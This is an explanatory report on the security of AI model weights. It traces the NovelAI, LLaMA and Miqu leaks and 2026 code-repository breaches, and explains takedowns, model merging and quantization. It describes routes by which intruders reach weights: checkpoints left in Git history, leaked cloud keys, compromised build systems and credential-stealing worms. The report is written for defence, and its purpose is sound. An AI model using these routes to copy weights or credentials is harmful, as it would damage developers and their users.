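# Lessons from the NovelAI leak for the security of AI model weights

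## The NovelAI breach of October 2022 and the spread of its weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and matching software can run the model without the company that made it. In October 2022 intruders took the code and image-model weights of NovelAI, a small subscription service for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures, and people were soon running them on their own computers. The weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, spread in much the same way five months later. Larger developers guard the same kind of file, which is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy.

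### What a copy contains

NovelAI built its image model on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model from the company Stability AI. Such a model converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with other numbers, called weights, in a long, fixed series of multiplications and additions that produces a picture. Ordinary software carries out these steps, and anyone could download Stable Diffusion's. The weights come from training, and the developer saves them in a file called a checkpoint.

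A program can run the checkpoint without contacting the developer. A subscription service keeps control only because the file stays on its own servers and customers send requests to them. The payment check, any request filter and the off switch are all part of the server, so a copy of the file includes none of them.

The size of the file follows from a simple rule:

size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

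Stable Diffusion 1.x has about 1.07 billion weights, or parameters, in three parts: a text encoder that processes the prompt, a U-Net that turns noise into a compressed picture step by step, and a decoder (the VAE) that expands the result into pixels. At 4 bytes per weight, the file is about 4.3 gigabytes and takes under six minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. Storing each weight in 2 bytes halves the file, which is consistent with the "two gigabyte file" that Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, described in October 2022 in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, an edited transcript.

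Mostaque also said that training the base model took 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, at about $4 an hour, for a total cost of about $600,000. That much computing is equivalent to running 256 chips for 24 days. These figures exclude NovelAI's own fine-tuning (further training on new data) on anime images.

### The breach

NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, had sold an AI story-writing service since June 2021 and launched its image service on 3 October 2022, for $10 to $25 a month. Nieman Lab described rumours spreading quickly on Japanese Twitter that the generator merely copied human artists' work, and the company had to pause the service for emergency maintenance. On 6 October, intruders got into its repository on GitHub, which hosts source code for other firms. Anlatan announced the breach, and a torrent containing the files followed. Torrent downloaders pass pieces of a file to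 one another, so there is no central server to shut off.

NovelAI at first confirmed less than users were reporting. According to guide.novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a page in a volunteer-run Chinese guide, the company acknowledged that some of its software and source code had leaked. stopleakedmodel (2023), a Hugging Face user who objected to the copies, wrote of unauthorised access to NovelAI's GitHub "and secondary repositories". The company's clearest confirmation that the model itself had leaked came eight weeks after the breach, in a takedown notice to GitHub in which Anlatan (2022) complained, under penalty of perjury, of a user "distributing our model and development code".

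Most other details about the leak's contents come from people who downloaded them. An anonymous guide from December 2023, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, identifies the leaked model as NovelAI's first version, V1, and says V2 never leaked. The leak also exposed part of NovelAI's training method, because it included training code. Drawing on that code, the guide explains that the company removed artists' names, dropped comic pages, and captioned each picture with a shuffled selection of tags.

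No public account explains how the intruders got in. A stolen password, an exposed access key and a careless or disloyal insider would all fit what Anlatan disclosed, so defenders can't use the case to decide which of these risks to address first.

### From leaked file to working tool

Most people who wanted anime pictures could not have done much with a checkpoint alone. They needed a graphical interface, and a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 had already made a popular free one for Stable Diffusion. NovelAI's model kept most of Stable Diffusion's design, so the interface needed only modest changes to run it.

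NovelAI explained several of the differences in a technical post that October. It took the prompt's encoding from the second-to-last layer of the text encoder, where Stable Diffusion uses the last, and tripled the maximum prompt length from 75 to 225 tokens (the word fragments that the encoder reads). Users quickly closed the remaining gap. By 10 October, guide.novelai.dev reported that the interface would start on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. The next day, it listed a new setting that brought the pictures close to those from the official service.

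One addition caused a public quarrel. NovelAI used what it called hypernetworks, small add-on networks that steer a large model without altering its weights. They act on Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, where the unfinished picture draws on the prompt. Such a layer normally turns the encoded prompt *c* into two sets of numbers, keys and values:

K = W_K · c and V = W_V · c

A hypernetwork first passes *c* through two small networks, *h*_k and *h*_v:

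K = W_K · *h*_k(c) and V = W_V · *h*_v(c)

Just after the leak, AUTOMATIC published *added support for hypernetworks*, a change to the interface's code that let users load NovelAI's leaked add-ons alongside the leaked model. Each small network in these add-ons computes a correction and adds it to the original input, giving *h*(x) = x + W₂W₁x, omitting constant terms.

Moderators of Stability AI's Discord community asked AUTOMATIC to remove the feature, telling him that NovelAI's core developers believed the code must derive from the stolen source. AUTOMATIC refused, and Stability AI banned him from the community. Mostaque defended the ban, saying the company would not support stolen code and citing liability and safety.

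According to the summary on guide.novelai.dev, AUTOMATIC replied that he had written the code himself from open research. He pointed to a function published in December 2021 and said that hypernetworks were not unique to the leaked model. He also said that NovelAI had used his code. Mostaque's account, as imaginAIry recorded it, partly supports this last claim. He said that NovelAI had admitted that copied code had got into its software, removed it once someone pointed it out, and apologised.

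The name "hypernetworks" is confusing because researchers had used it since 2016 for networks that generate another network's weights, while NovelAI insisted that its own technique, which it dated to 2021, was different. If so, publication of the earlier technique would not show that NovelAI's had already been published.

The code that AUTOMATIC published doesn't settle the question either. Its working part is short enough for a competent programmer to write from a description. But the same change includes an unused function that refers to a setting, `noise_cond`, which the change never defines. The function looks like a fragment of another program, though nothing in it identifies which one. Who wrote the code mattered little to the spread of the weights. Stability AI could expel a developer from its chat server, but the interface remained on GitHub, where anyone could download it.

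### Why takedowns could not recall the model

On 19 October, the editors of guide.novelai.dev noted that links to the files had started to fail and asked readers with spare capacity to host backup links.

On 30 November Anlatan asked GitHub to remove a repository and 23 forks of it, which are copies under other users' accounts. GitHub's form treats every fork as a separate repository that the complainant must find and list. Sixteen of the forks still had NovelAI in their names but the main repository did not, which suggests that its owner had renamed it after other people copied it. Anlatan had caught the owner distributing its property once before.

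The repository held a piece of NovelAI's server software, called hydra, and a page of links to the leaked files. Removing the repository took down that code and the links, but the weights remained on the disks of everyone who had downloaded them through the links or the torrent.

A leak of model weights is irreversible because every copy is perfect, runs on its own, and can be the source of any number of further copies. A recall therefore has to reach all of them, and a takedown campaign that removes nearly every copy can still fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand people hold the file and each independently has a 99 percent chance of deleting it. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

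Takedowns may still make a file harder to find, which has some value when most would-be users are casual. But enthusiasts counteract takedowns. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe a cycle in which people download open image and video models, modify them and upload the results. They also found a website dedicated to archiving models from Civitai, a popular sharing site, so that the models stay available if Civitai removes them.

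### Merging

Modified versions raise a further difficulty, because they need not contain the leaked file in any recognisable form. A merge is a new model made by averaging two models of the same design, weight by weight:

M = aA + (1 − a)B

Here A and B are the two sets of weights and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of A. Averaging takes minutes and requires no training. It tends to give usable results when both models derive from the same base model, because fine-tuning changes the weights only modestly.

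Take A as the leaked model and B as a public one, and merge them equally. The result is M₁ = ½A + ½B. Someone else downloads M₁ and merges it equally with a third model, C:

M₂ = ½M₁ + ½C = ¼A + ¼B + ½C

The leaked model, A, now makes up only a quarter of M₂, but it can't be cut out of the file because every one of the billion numbers is a blend. Someone who had an exact copy of A and knew the recipe could subtract it, but this would only create another file, and M₂ would still be in circulation. The person who made M₂ may not know that it contains A.

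The share also overstates how much of NovelAI's work is present. Write S for the public Stable Diffusion weights and ΔA for the changes that NovelAI's training made to them, so that A = S + ΔA. If B and C started from S as well, the merge comes to

M₂ = S + ¼ΔA + ¼ΔB + ½ΔC

Only the term ¼ΔA came from NovelAI. The rest was public to begin with, or someone else's.

Users have accused particular models of containing the leaked weights. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, one user made the accusation in the title of a discussion on the page for Anything v4.0, and also named AbyssOrangeMix2. Another discussion, opened by a user called stopleakedmodel, raised the leak on the page for endlessMix. Neither title comes with proof. Comparing weights could supply some, by checking whether a suspect model differs from Stable Diffusion in the same directions as NovelAI's model does. A similar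 drawing style would prove very little, since two models trained on similar pictures may produce similar images.

### The leak and the market for anime art

Because the leak was sudden, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) could treat it as a natural experiment in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*. They studied Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where customers post commissions and artists take them up, collecting 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 and computing weekly averages for two categories. They expected the leak to affect *tachie*, full-body standing drawings of a character, which NovelAI's model draws well. They used wallpaper for comparison because they thought the model was unlikely to produce elaborate wallpapers.

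The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in tachie orders after the leak and subtracts the change in wallpaper orders over the same weeks. If the two markets would otherwise have moved in parallel, what remains is the effect of the leak. In the regression

log y = category effect + week effect + β × (tachie, after the leak) + error

β is that effect, and *y* is in turn the average price, the number of orders and the total revenue. Zhang and colleagues read β directly as a percentage, which works only when it is small. The exact change is e^β − 1, and here the two are far apart.

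| Outcome | β | Change as reported by Zhang and colleagues | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Orders | 1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | 0.567 | +56% | +76% |

Either way, orders became cheaper and much more numerous, and total revenue rose. Personal commissions accounted for most of the growth. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97 percent of the orders completed after it, so newcomers selling machine-made pictures did not take over the platform. Zhang and colleagues concluded that artists should welcome the technology.

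The study's design cannot support that conclusion. It has one affected category and one for comparison, so anything else that made tachie and wallpaper diverge that autumn would look like an effect of the leak. The significance tests do not solve this problem, because they rest on only two groups and produce standard errors around 10⁻¹⁵, a sign that the calculation has failed. The fall in the average price is also ambiguous. Prices for commercial orders barely fell, and an influx of small personal commissions would lower the average even if no artist charged less for the same drawing. The study takes prices and revenue from the lower end of the budget that customers posted, and its main figures include uncompleted orders, although completed orders alone show the same pattern. The data also do not record which artists or customers used the leaked model.

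A deeper problem is that Zhang and colleagues assume generative AI had not reached Chinese art markets before October, based on search trends from Baidu, China's largest search engine. Yet Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022, and a copy had reached the message board 4chan even earlier, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. People who could download NovelAI's files could in principle have downloaded those. The leak added a much better model for one style, when free tools for running it were improving daily and NovelAI's own launch had just drawn attention to it. The study measures the combined effect of these changes, so it can't isolate what would have happened if the same enthusiasts had spent that autumn fine-tuning the public model themselves.

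### NovelAI's own release

On 20 August 2024, about 22 months after the breach, NovelAI uploaded the V1 weights to Hugging Face. By then the company had moved on to V3, which was built on a newer base model. NovelAI described V1 on its download page as its "oldest anime model" and offered it "for research and personal use". The download includes the U-Net and the VAE but not the text encoder, which users can copy from the original release of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model NovelAI had built V1 on.

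Two licences apply at once. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M, Stable Diffusion's own licence, forbids a list of harmful uses. The Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 requires credit, rules out commercial use and obliges anyone who shares an adapted version to do so on the same terms. These terms give NovelAI a legal claim against people who break them, but no technical control over the file. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" once a model's weights are open. NovelAI has also released V2, again for research and personal use; according to the community guide, that model had never leaked.

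## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in March 2023

Unlike NovelAI, which published its weights only after it had moved on to newer models, Meta planned from the start to share LLaMA's, though only with people it approved. Meta announced four language models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, in *Introducing LLaMA* on 24 February 2023. It argued that few researchers could afford to train such models, and that this held back work on problems such as bias and false statements. Meta would consider applications from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use.

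The LLaMA models were unusually good for their size. *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests for access.

### The leak and Meta's response

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, a torrent of the models appeared on 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and confirmed that they matched. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) that someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA repository.

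The best account of the next few days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn (2023). Presser started downloading the torrent, found it slow, and noticed that one of the files he already had contained a working download link that Meta had apparently sent to the leaker. He publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a Cloudflare storage service, which charged nothing for downloads, and pointed his download script there instead.

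Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Motherboard quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The link in the torrent suggests, however, that the leaker had gone through the approval process and received the files. It is unclear whether the leaker was a genuine researcher who broke the terms or someone who should never have passed the check. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cited numerous Reddit comments that Meta granted access without much questioning. Presser expected that Meta could trace the leaker by matching the link against its records, but the company refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin.

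Meta also sent takedown notices, of which its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) had the widest effect. It reached GitHub on 20 March and named only Presser's repository, whereas Anlatan had listed forks of its stolen code one by one. GitHub has a broader procedure for networks of more than 100 repositories, and because Meta alleged that all or most of the forks infringed equally, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

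As with NovelAI, the takedown did not remove the weights themselves, because Presser's repository held only a script for downloading them. By then the torrent had been available for 17 days. The repository later returned to GitHub, possibly through a counter notice. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, an account holder can contest a takedown, and GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues.

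### The risk of approved recipients

Every approved recipient could download the LLaMA files, and nothing in the files prevented recipients from copying them again, although the licence prohibited it. The leak therefore did not require a break-in at Meta, whereas the NovelAI intruders had to get into the company's GitHub account.

The number of recipients matters a great deal here. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

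P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that each recipient had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak would be about 1 percent with ten recipients and about 98 percent with 4,000. To reduce the risk with 4,000 recipients to 50 percent, Meta would have needed each recipient's chance of leaking to be only about one in 5,800. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and real recipients are not fully independent, but the calculation shows why careful vetting alone is weak protection for a file with thousands of holders. RAND later advised developers to limit how many people can access the weights.

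A developer can give researchers access to a hosted service instead of the weights. This would have prevented the LLaMA leak, but it would also have limited the research that Meta wanted to encourage, because researchers cannot retrain a model or examine its internal workings through a service that only returns text.

### Running LLaMA on ordinary computers

At first, most people could make little use of the leaked weights. Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA, since most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. Early users also complained about poor output. Presser traced this to the default settings in Meta's code, which lacked a penalty for repetition, and published better settings.

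The hardware constraint weakened within days. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released *llama.cpp* (2023), a program that ran LLaMA on a computer's ordinary processor instead of a specialised graphics chip. He wrote that he had "hacked" it together in an evening. His main goal was to run the model on a MacBook using 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save space.

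Meta distributed the weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. The total size of the download confirms this. The four models have about 118 billion parameters between them, which at 2 bytes each comes to 236 gigabytes, and Presser's copy came to 235. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantization divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale *s*. It then replaces each weight *w* with a small integer *q*, chosen so that

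w ≈ s × q

For the 65-billion model, the sizes come out as follows.

| Bits per weight | Calculation | Size | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65 billion × 2 bytes | 130 GB | Two 80 GB A100 data-centre chips |
| 8 | 65 billion × 1 byte | 65 GB | One 80 GB A100 |
| 4 | 65 billion × ½ byte | about 33 GB | A MacBook with 64 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger because they also store the scales. In Gerganov's first published test, the 7-billion-parameter model took about 4 gigabytes, while the simple calculation gives 3.5. With the same overhead, the 65-billion-parameter model would need roughly 40 gigabytes, which still fits on the MacBook. Gerganov had tested only the smallest model and thought the largest would work "in theory". He also did not yet know how much the compression reduced quality.

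Developers still made quick progress. Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop on the night of 10 March and the 13-billion-parameter model, at just under 8 gigabytes, the next morning. On 12 March another developer ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a credit card, at about ten seconds per token. The next day a Pixel 6 phone generated one token every 26 seconds. The laptop versions were practical to use, but the Raspberry Pi and phone versions were only demonstrations. Compression made the leaked weights easier to run and, because the files were smaller, easier to copy.

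### Alpaca and what depended on the leak

The LLaMA models Meta released continued whatever text they received and, unlike ChatGPT, did not reliably follow instructions. On 13 March a Stanford group showed that others could cheaply train them to do so. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Alpaca*. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, gave samples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and had it generate more, producing 52,000 instructions and answers for under $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these, which took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost under $100. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

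In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. That is a striking result for $600, but the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. The test also used single instructions, many of them for everyday tasks such as writing emails. One of the researchers, Tatsunori Hashimoto, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA. The cheap final step worked because Meta had already paid for LLaMA's expensive initial training.

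Alpaca would have existed without the leak, because Stanford had the weights with Meta's approval, as VentureBeat pointed out in *Meta and Google news adds fuel to the open source AI fire*. People still often list it among the leak's consequences. Llama.cpp would quite possibly have existed too, since a single programmer with approved access could have written it, and Gerganov's instructions left users to obtain the weights themselves.

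Many people could use this work without asking Meta only because LLaMA had leaked. Taori and colleagues published their data and code but held back Alpaca's weights while they sought guidance from Meta. They closed their public demonstration on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could take the published data and repeat the fine-tuning for about $100. By early April more than 2,400 GitHub users had forked the code.

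### The dispute over harm

Soon after the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Biderman was instead concerned that disregarding Meta's terms would damage trust and make companies less willing to share models with academics.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of a subcommittee on technology and the law, took a position similar to Ladish's in a US Senate (2023) letter of 6 June to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They criticised the release's "seemingly minimal protections" and said that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what risk assessment it had made, how it had tried to track misuse, and whether it had considered offering access through its own servers. They also acknowledged that open models help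 researchers find flaws and limit the power of a few large companies.

The way the files got out supports the criticism of Meta's access controls. The senators had weaker evidence for their conclusion that Meta had apparently made no meaningful risk assessment, which they inferred from what the company had published. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son asking a parent for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This was accurate, but training LLaMA to refuse would have given limited protection once the weights were public, because users could fine-tune the refusals away.

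The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in March that a wave of disinformation need not follow the leak. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that slightly weaker models had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. Because there were many reports of students cheating and websites publishing machine-written filler, they doubted that malicious use was common but unreported. They argued that writing text is not the main expense for propagandists, who have to reach and persuade an audience, or for spammers, who have to find the few people who will fall for a scam. They did think that personalised conversation could be a more serious threat than cheap bulk text.

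As a test of their own view, they proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use over the following months. But an absence of reports is weaker evidence that a model isn't being misused when the model has leaked than when a company hosts it. A company that runs a model on its servers can look for abuse in its records, but nobody keeps such records for thousands of private copies.

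Later evidence supports part of their argument. Recorded Future (2024), a company that tracks online threats, described CopyCop, a probably Russian influence network that used language models to produce material about the US elections. The company judged this content unlikely to have as much impact as targeted material. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reported that the network had begun running models on its own machines and probably used two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3. It found only marginal improvements in the network's overall methods.

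People do use downloadable models maliciously, and propagandists value having a copy that no company controls. But CopyCop used Llama 3, an open-weight model that Meta released deliberately, so it is not evidence of harm from the 2023 leak. CopyCop's limited gains are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that text was never the main obstacle. However, those gains concern one network and one kind of misuse, so we can infer little from them about fraud, or about what the same people would do with a far more capable model.

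### Llama 2

Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* that on 18 July 2023 Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available free for research and commercial use. Businesses could already download the leaked LLaMA, but they had no licence to build products on it.

Meta did not cite the leak in its public explanations for releasing Llama 2. According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, Zuckerberg defended openness in June by pointing to the limited abilities of current systems and the much larger models at Google and OpenAI. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, told The Verge (2023) that the company was balancing the benefits of sharing information against possible costs to its business. The leak may still have influenced the decision, since developers were already building on LLaMA and restricted access had failed, but that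 is an inference from the timing.

### The Miqu leak of January 2024

The French company Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it performed close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked model was an old one that Mistral had trained from Llama 2. The customer had received a quantised copy with a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's source.

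Mistral had far fewer recipients to watch than Meta, only "a few selected customers" according to Mensch, but an employee of one of them still leaked the model. Approving a customer meant trusting everyone there who had access to the file. A watermark, like Meta's personal download links, may help a developer identify who leaked a model, and the prospect of being caught may deter some people. It can't stop someone who accepts that risk or hasn't thought about it.

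Mensch proposed an edit to the model's Hugging Face page with the comment "Might consider attribution", but did not demand a takedown. About a year later, miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, still offered the files in three sizes, from 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes. Other users had meanwhile converted the weights back to a 16-bit format, which makes them easier to modify but does not restore the lost precision. One builder then stacked three overlapping blocks of consecutive layers from the 80-layer model to make a 120-layer version. The page for that version, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, credits both Mistral and the leaked upload.

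## Code repositories as a way to reach weights

Meta and Mistral lost control of weights they had shared with others. NovelAI had kept its image model private, but the weights still leaked after intruders got into the company's GitHub account. Developers normally store weights separately from code, since a checkpoint can be many gigabytes and GitHub rejects ordinary files over 100 megabytes. But the code still has to find and load the weights, so a repository can lead an intruder to weights stored elsewhere.

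### From the code to the weights

The simplest mistake is to save a checkpoint in the same repository as the code. Git, the version-control software that GitHub runs on, has an extension for large files, and anyone with access to the repository can normally download those files too. Deleting the checkpoint later gives little protection, because Git keeps a project's earlier versions and an intruder can restore the file from one of them.

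A program that fetches weights from cloud storage needs an address and usually an access key. Programmers are supposed to keep keys out of the code, but someone may paste one in for a quick test and remove it the next day, and the key then stays in the repository's history. In April 2022 intruders stole tokens, strings of characters that let one program log in to another without a password. They used the tokens to copy private repositories belonging to npm, a service for sharing JavaScript code. According to *GitHub* (Dissent, 2022), a post on DataBreaches.Net, they allegedly found a key to Amazon's cloud in those repositories, and they ended up with the credentials of nearly 100,000 npm users. A key to stored checkpoints would have let them copy weights in the same way.

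Attackers can also reach weights through automated build systems, which test and package a project's code whenever someone changes it. These systems may hold keys for downloading weights or copying them to the company's servers. An attacker who can make a build system run altered instructions can have it send out those keys. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* described a campaign of this kind in November 2026. The attackers used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to propose changes to 61,764 repositories, aiming to steal cloud credentials through automated workflows.

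A developer's computer may be the weakest point, because it often holds logins for both the code host and cloud storage. An intruder who has both logins doesn't need to search the code.

Nobody outside NovelAI knows which of these routes the intruders took. In the takedown notice that GitHub (2022) published, Anlatan said that its server code came from a private repository, but did not say where it had kept the weights. stopleakedmodel mentioned "secondary repositories", which would be consistent with a checkpoint saved in one of them, but the post gave no source. The documented facts are that intruders got into a private code repository and that the weights came out in the same breach. Each of these routes is only a possible link between the two.

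### The Suno breach

In July 2026 a hacker gave the news site 404 Media source code from Suno, a company whose AI model generates songs. The hacker said they got in with one employee's credentials for GitHub and cloud services, which a worm called Shai-Hulud had stolen (*Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*).

The Shai-Hulud worm spreads through npm. Once a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the developer's computer and cloud accounts for credentials. It then uses the developer's npm login to infect the developer's own packages, up to 100 of them in one version that Datadog Security Labs examined. Expel's *Stories from the SOC* reports that the worm also reads the secret stores where cloud customers are supposed to keep their keys. Moving a key from code into such a store therefore gives little protection if the developer's ordinary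 login can open the store.

The stolen code seems to date from 2023 and 2024 and includes instructions for collecting training data from other sites. Record labels were suing Suno over copyright, and one file recorded 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. Suno said that the November 2025 incident "primarily involved outdated source code" and no sensitive personal information. But *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users* (Varvaris, 2026) reported that the stolen data included more than 55 million email addresses and tens of thousands of purchase records showing names, addresses and partial card details.

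Public reports of the Suno breach mention code and customer records but not weights. This is only weak evidence that the weights were safe, because the worm collected cloud credentials as well as GitHub ones, and Suno has not explained what those credentials could access.

### The Claude Code release

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic leaked, without an intruder, the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets its Claude models write and edit software on a user's computer. A routine update that Anthropic published on npm included a file meant for internal debugging. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code. On that account, the leak is a real case of a storage address exposing material kept elsewhere, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI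 coding tool's source code*, reported that the company appeared to have uploaded the original code directly to npm.

The Claude Code leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, but no weights. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and said that it exposed no customer data or credentials. Roy Paz, a security researcher, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. If so, the safeguards were inadequate. An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

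People copied the code to GitHub within hours. Anthropic sent a takedown notice, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Many of them held no leaked code. One belonged to a developer known as Theo, whose only change to his copy of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository was a small edit he had proposed. GitHub usually separates forks that a notice doesn't name from those it does, so the unnamed ones stay online (GitHub, *A Better DMCA Process*). This time it disabled the whole network, as it had after Meta's LLaMA notice, and the network apparently included forks of the public repository.

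Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the overreach was unintentional. Anthropic then withdrew its complaint against all but one repository and 96 forks, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic retracts mass GitHub takedown after accidentally leaking Claude Code source code* (2026). Those 97 were about 1 percent of the repositories GitHub had disabled. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, a programmer had meanwhile used AI tools to rewrite the leaked code in other programming languages. This version stayed available.

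### The breach of GitHub itself

GitHub itself was attacked in May 2026. Its *Investigation update* (2026) reports that on 18 May the company detected a compromised employee computer with a poisoned extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. The attacker claimed to have copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, and GitHub said its own findings were "directionally consistent" with that figure. The security company Sophos, which reconstructed the attack from GitHub's statements and press reports, said the extension collected the developer's access tokens and other secrets.

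GitHub had found no evidence that the attacker reached customers' own repositories, though some of its internal repositories contained excerpts of customers' support conversations. It did not mention model weights. GitHub began replacing its most important credentials the same day. On 26 May it told customers who run its software on their own servers to accept a new signing key, which lets them check that an update is genuine.

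Similar thefts continued that autumn. Intruders used stolen employee credentials to copy private repositories from Meta but did not breach its internal systems, according to The Yeshiva World's *META DATA BREACH*. Jungco (2026) reported in *1Password GitHub Breach Exposes Customer Data, Source Code* that the password manager company 1Password lost source code and customer data through a GitHub account.

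### Losing code and losing weights

A company can recover from losing its code far more easily than from losing its weights. When an intruder copied source code from Okta, which sells login software, the company said on its website that it "does not rely on the confidentiality of its source code" for security, The Record reported. Okta can say this because the code alone doesn't let anyone into its service. A developer can cancel any keys in the stolen files and fix the flaws a thief might find, and the copy becomes outdated as the product changes. GitHub could replace its signing key within days, but NovelAI had no comparable way to make a copied checkpoint stop working.

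The two also differ in what a thief can do with them. Claude Code is a harness, software that gives a language model instructions and tools, but the model itself runs on Anthropic's servers. Someone with the harness can study it or connect it to another model, but still can't run Claude. A thief could run NovelAI's weights with software that was already free.

Code, however, is easier to imitate legally. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) points out that copyright covers code only as written, so a rival may generally study how a program works and write something similar. Weights are hard to reproduce from a description because the rival would have to pay for its own training run.

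A code leak can still make weights less safe. Paz worried less about direct access to Anthropic's models than about what the code revealed about the company's internal interfaces and processes. Those details could help an attacker work out where to look next.

### What each defence would have stopped

Keeping weights out of code repositories would have prevented the NovelAI leak only if the intruders found a checkpoint in one. A written rule is unlikely to be enough. Meta prohibited its staff from storing users' personal information on platforms like GitHub, yet an investigation found that some had ended up there by mistake. A check that automatically rejects checkpoint files would be more reliable.

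Credentials should also expire quickly and give access to as little as possible. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes an attacker who used one token to copy about 170 private repositories through a former employee's account at the security company CrowdSec. Limiting the token to one repository would have protected the rest, and cancelling it when the employee left would have prevented the copying altogether. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes a worse outcome for LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models. Attackers used a leaked master key that nobody had cancelled, stole GitHub tokens and published a malicious release. Short lifetimes help less against a worm like Shai-Hulud, which can use a credential within minutes of finding it.

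Scanning finds keys that people have left in files, but it has to cover old versions as well as current ones. Because a deleted key remains in old versions, the owner must also cancel it. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reported that more than half a million working credentials were in public repositories. About 200,000 of them had appeared after GitHub began blocking uploads by default when it recognised a credential in them. Attackers also scan for keys. Shai-Hulud, for example, runs TruffleHog, a tool that defenders also use. In the npm case, finding the Amazon key with a scan and cancelling it could have made it useless before the intruders found it.

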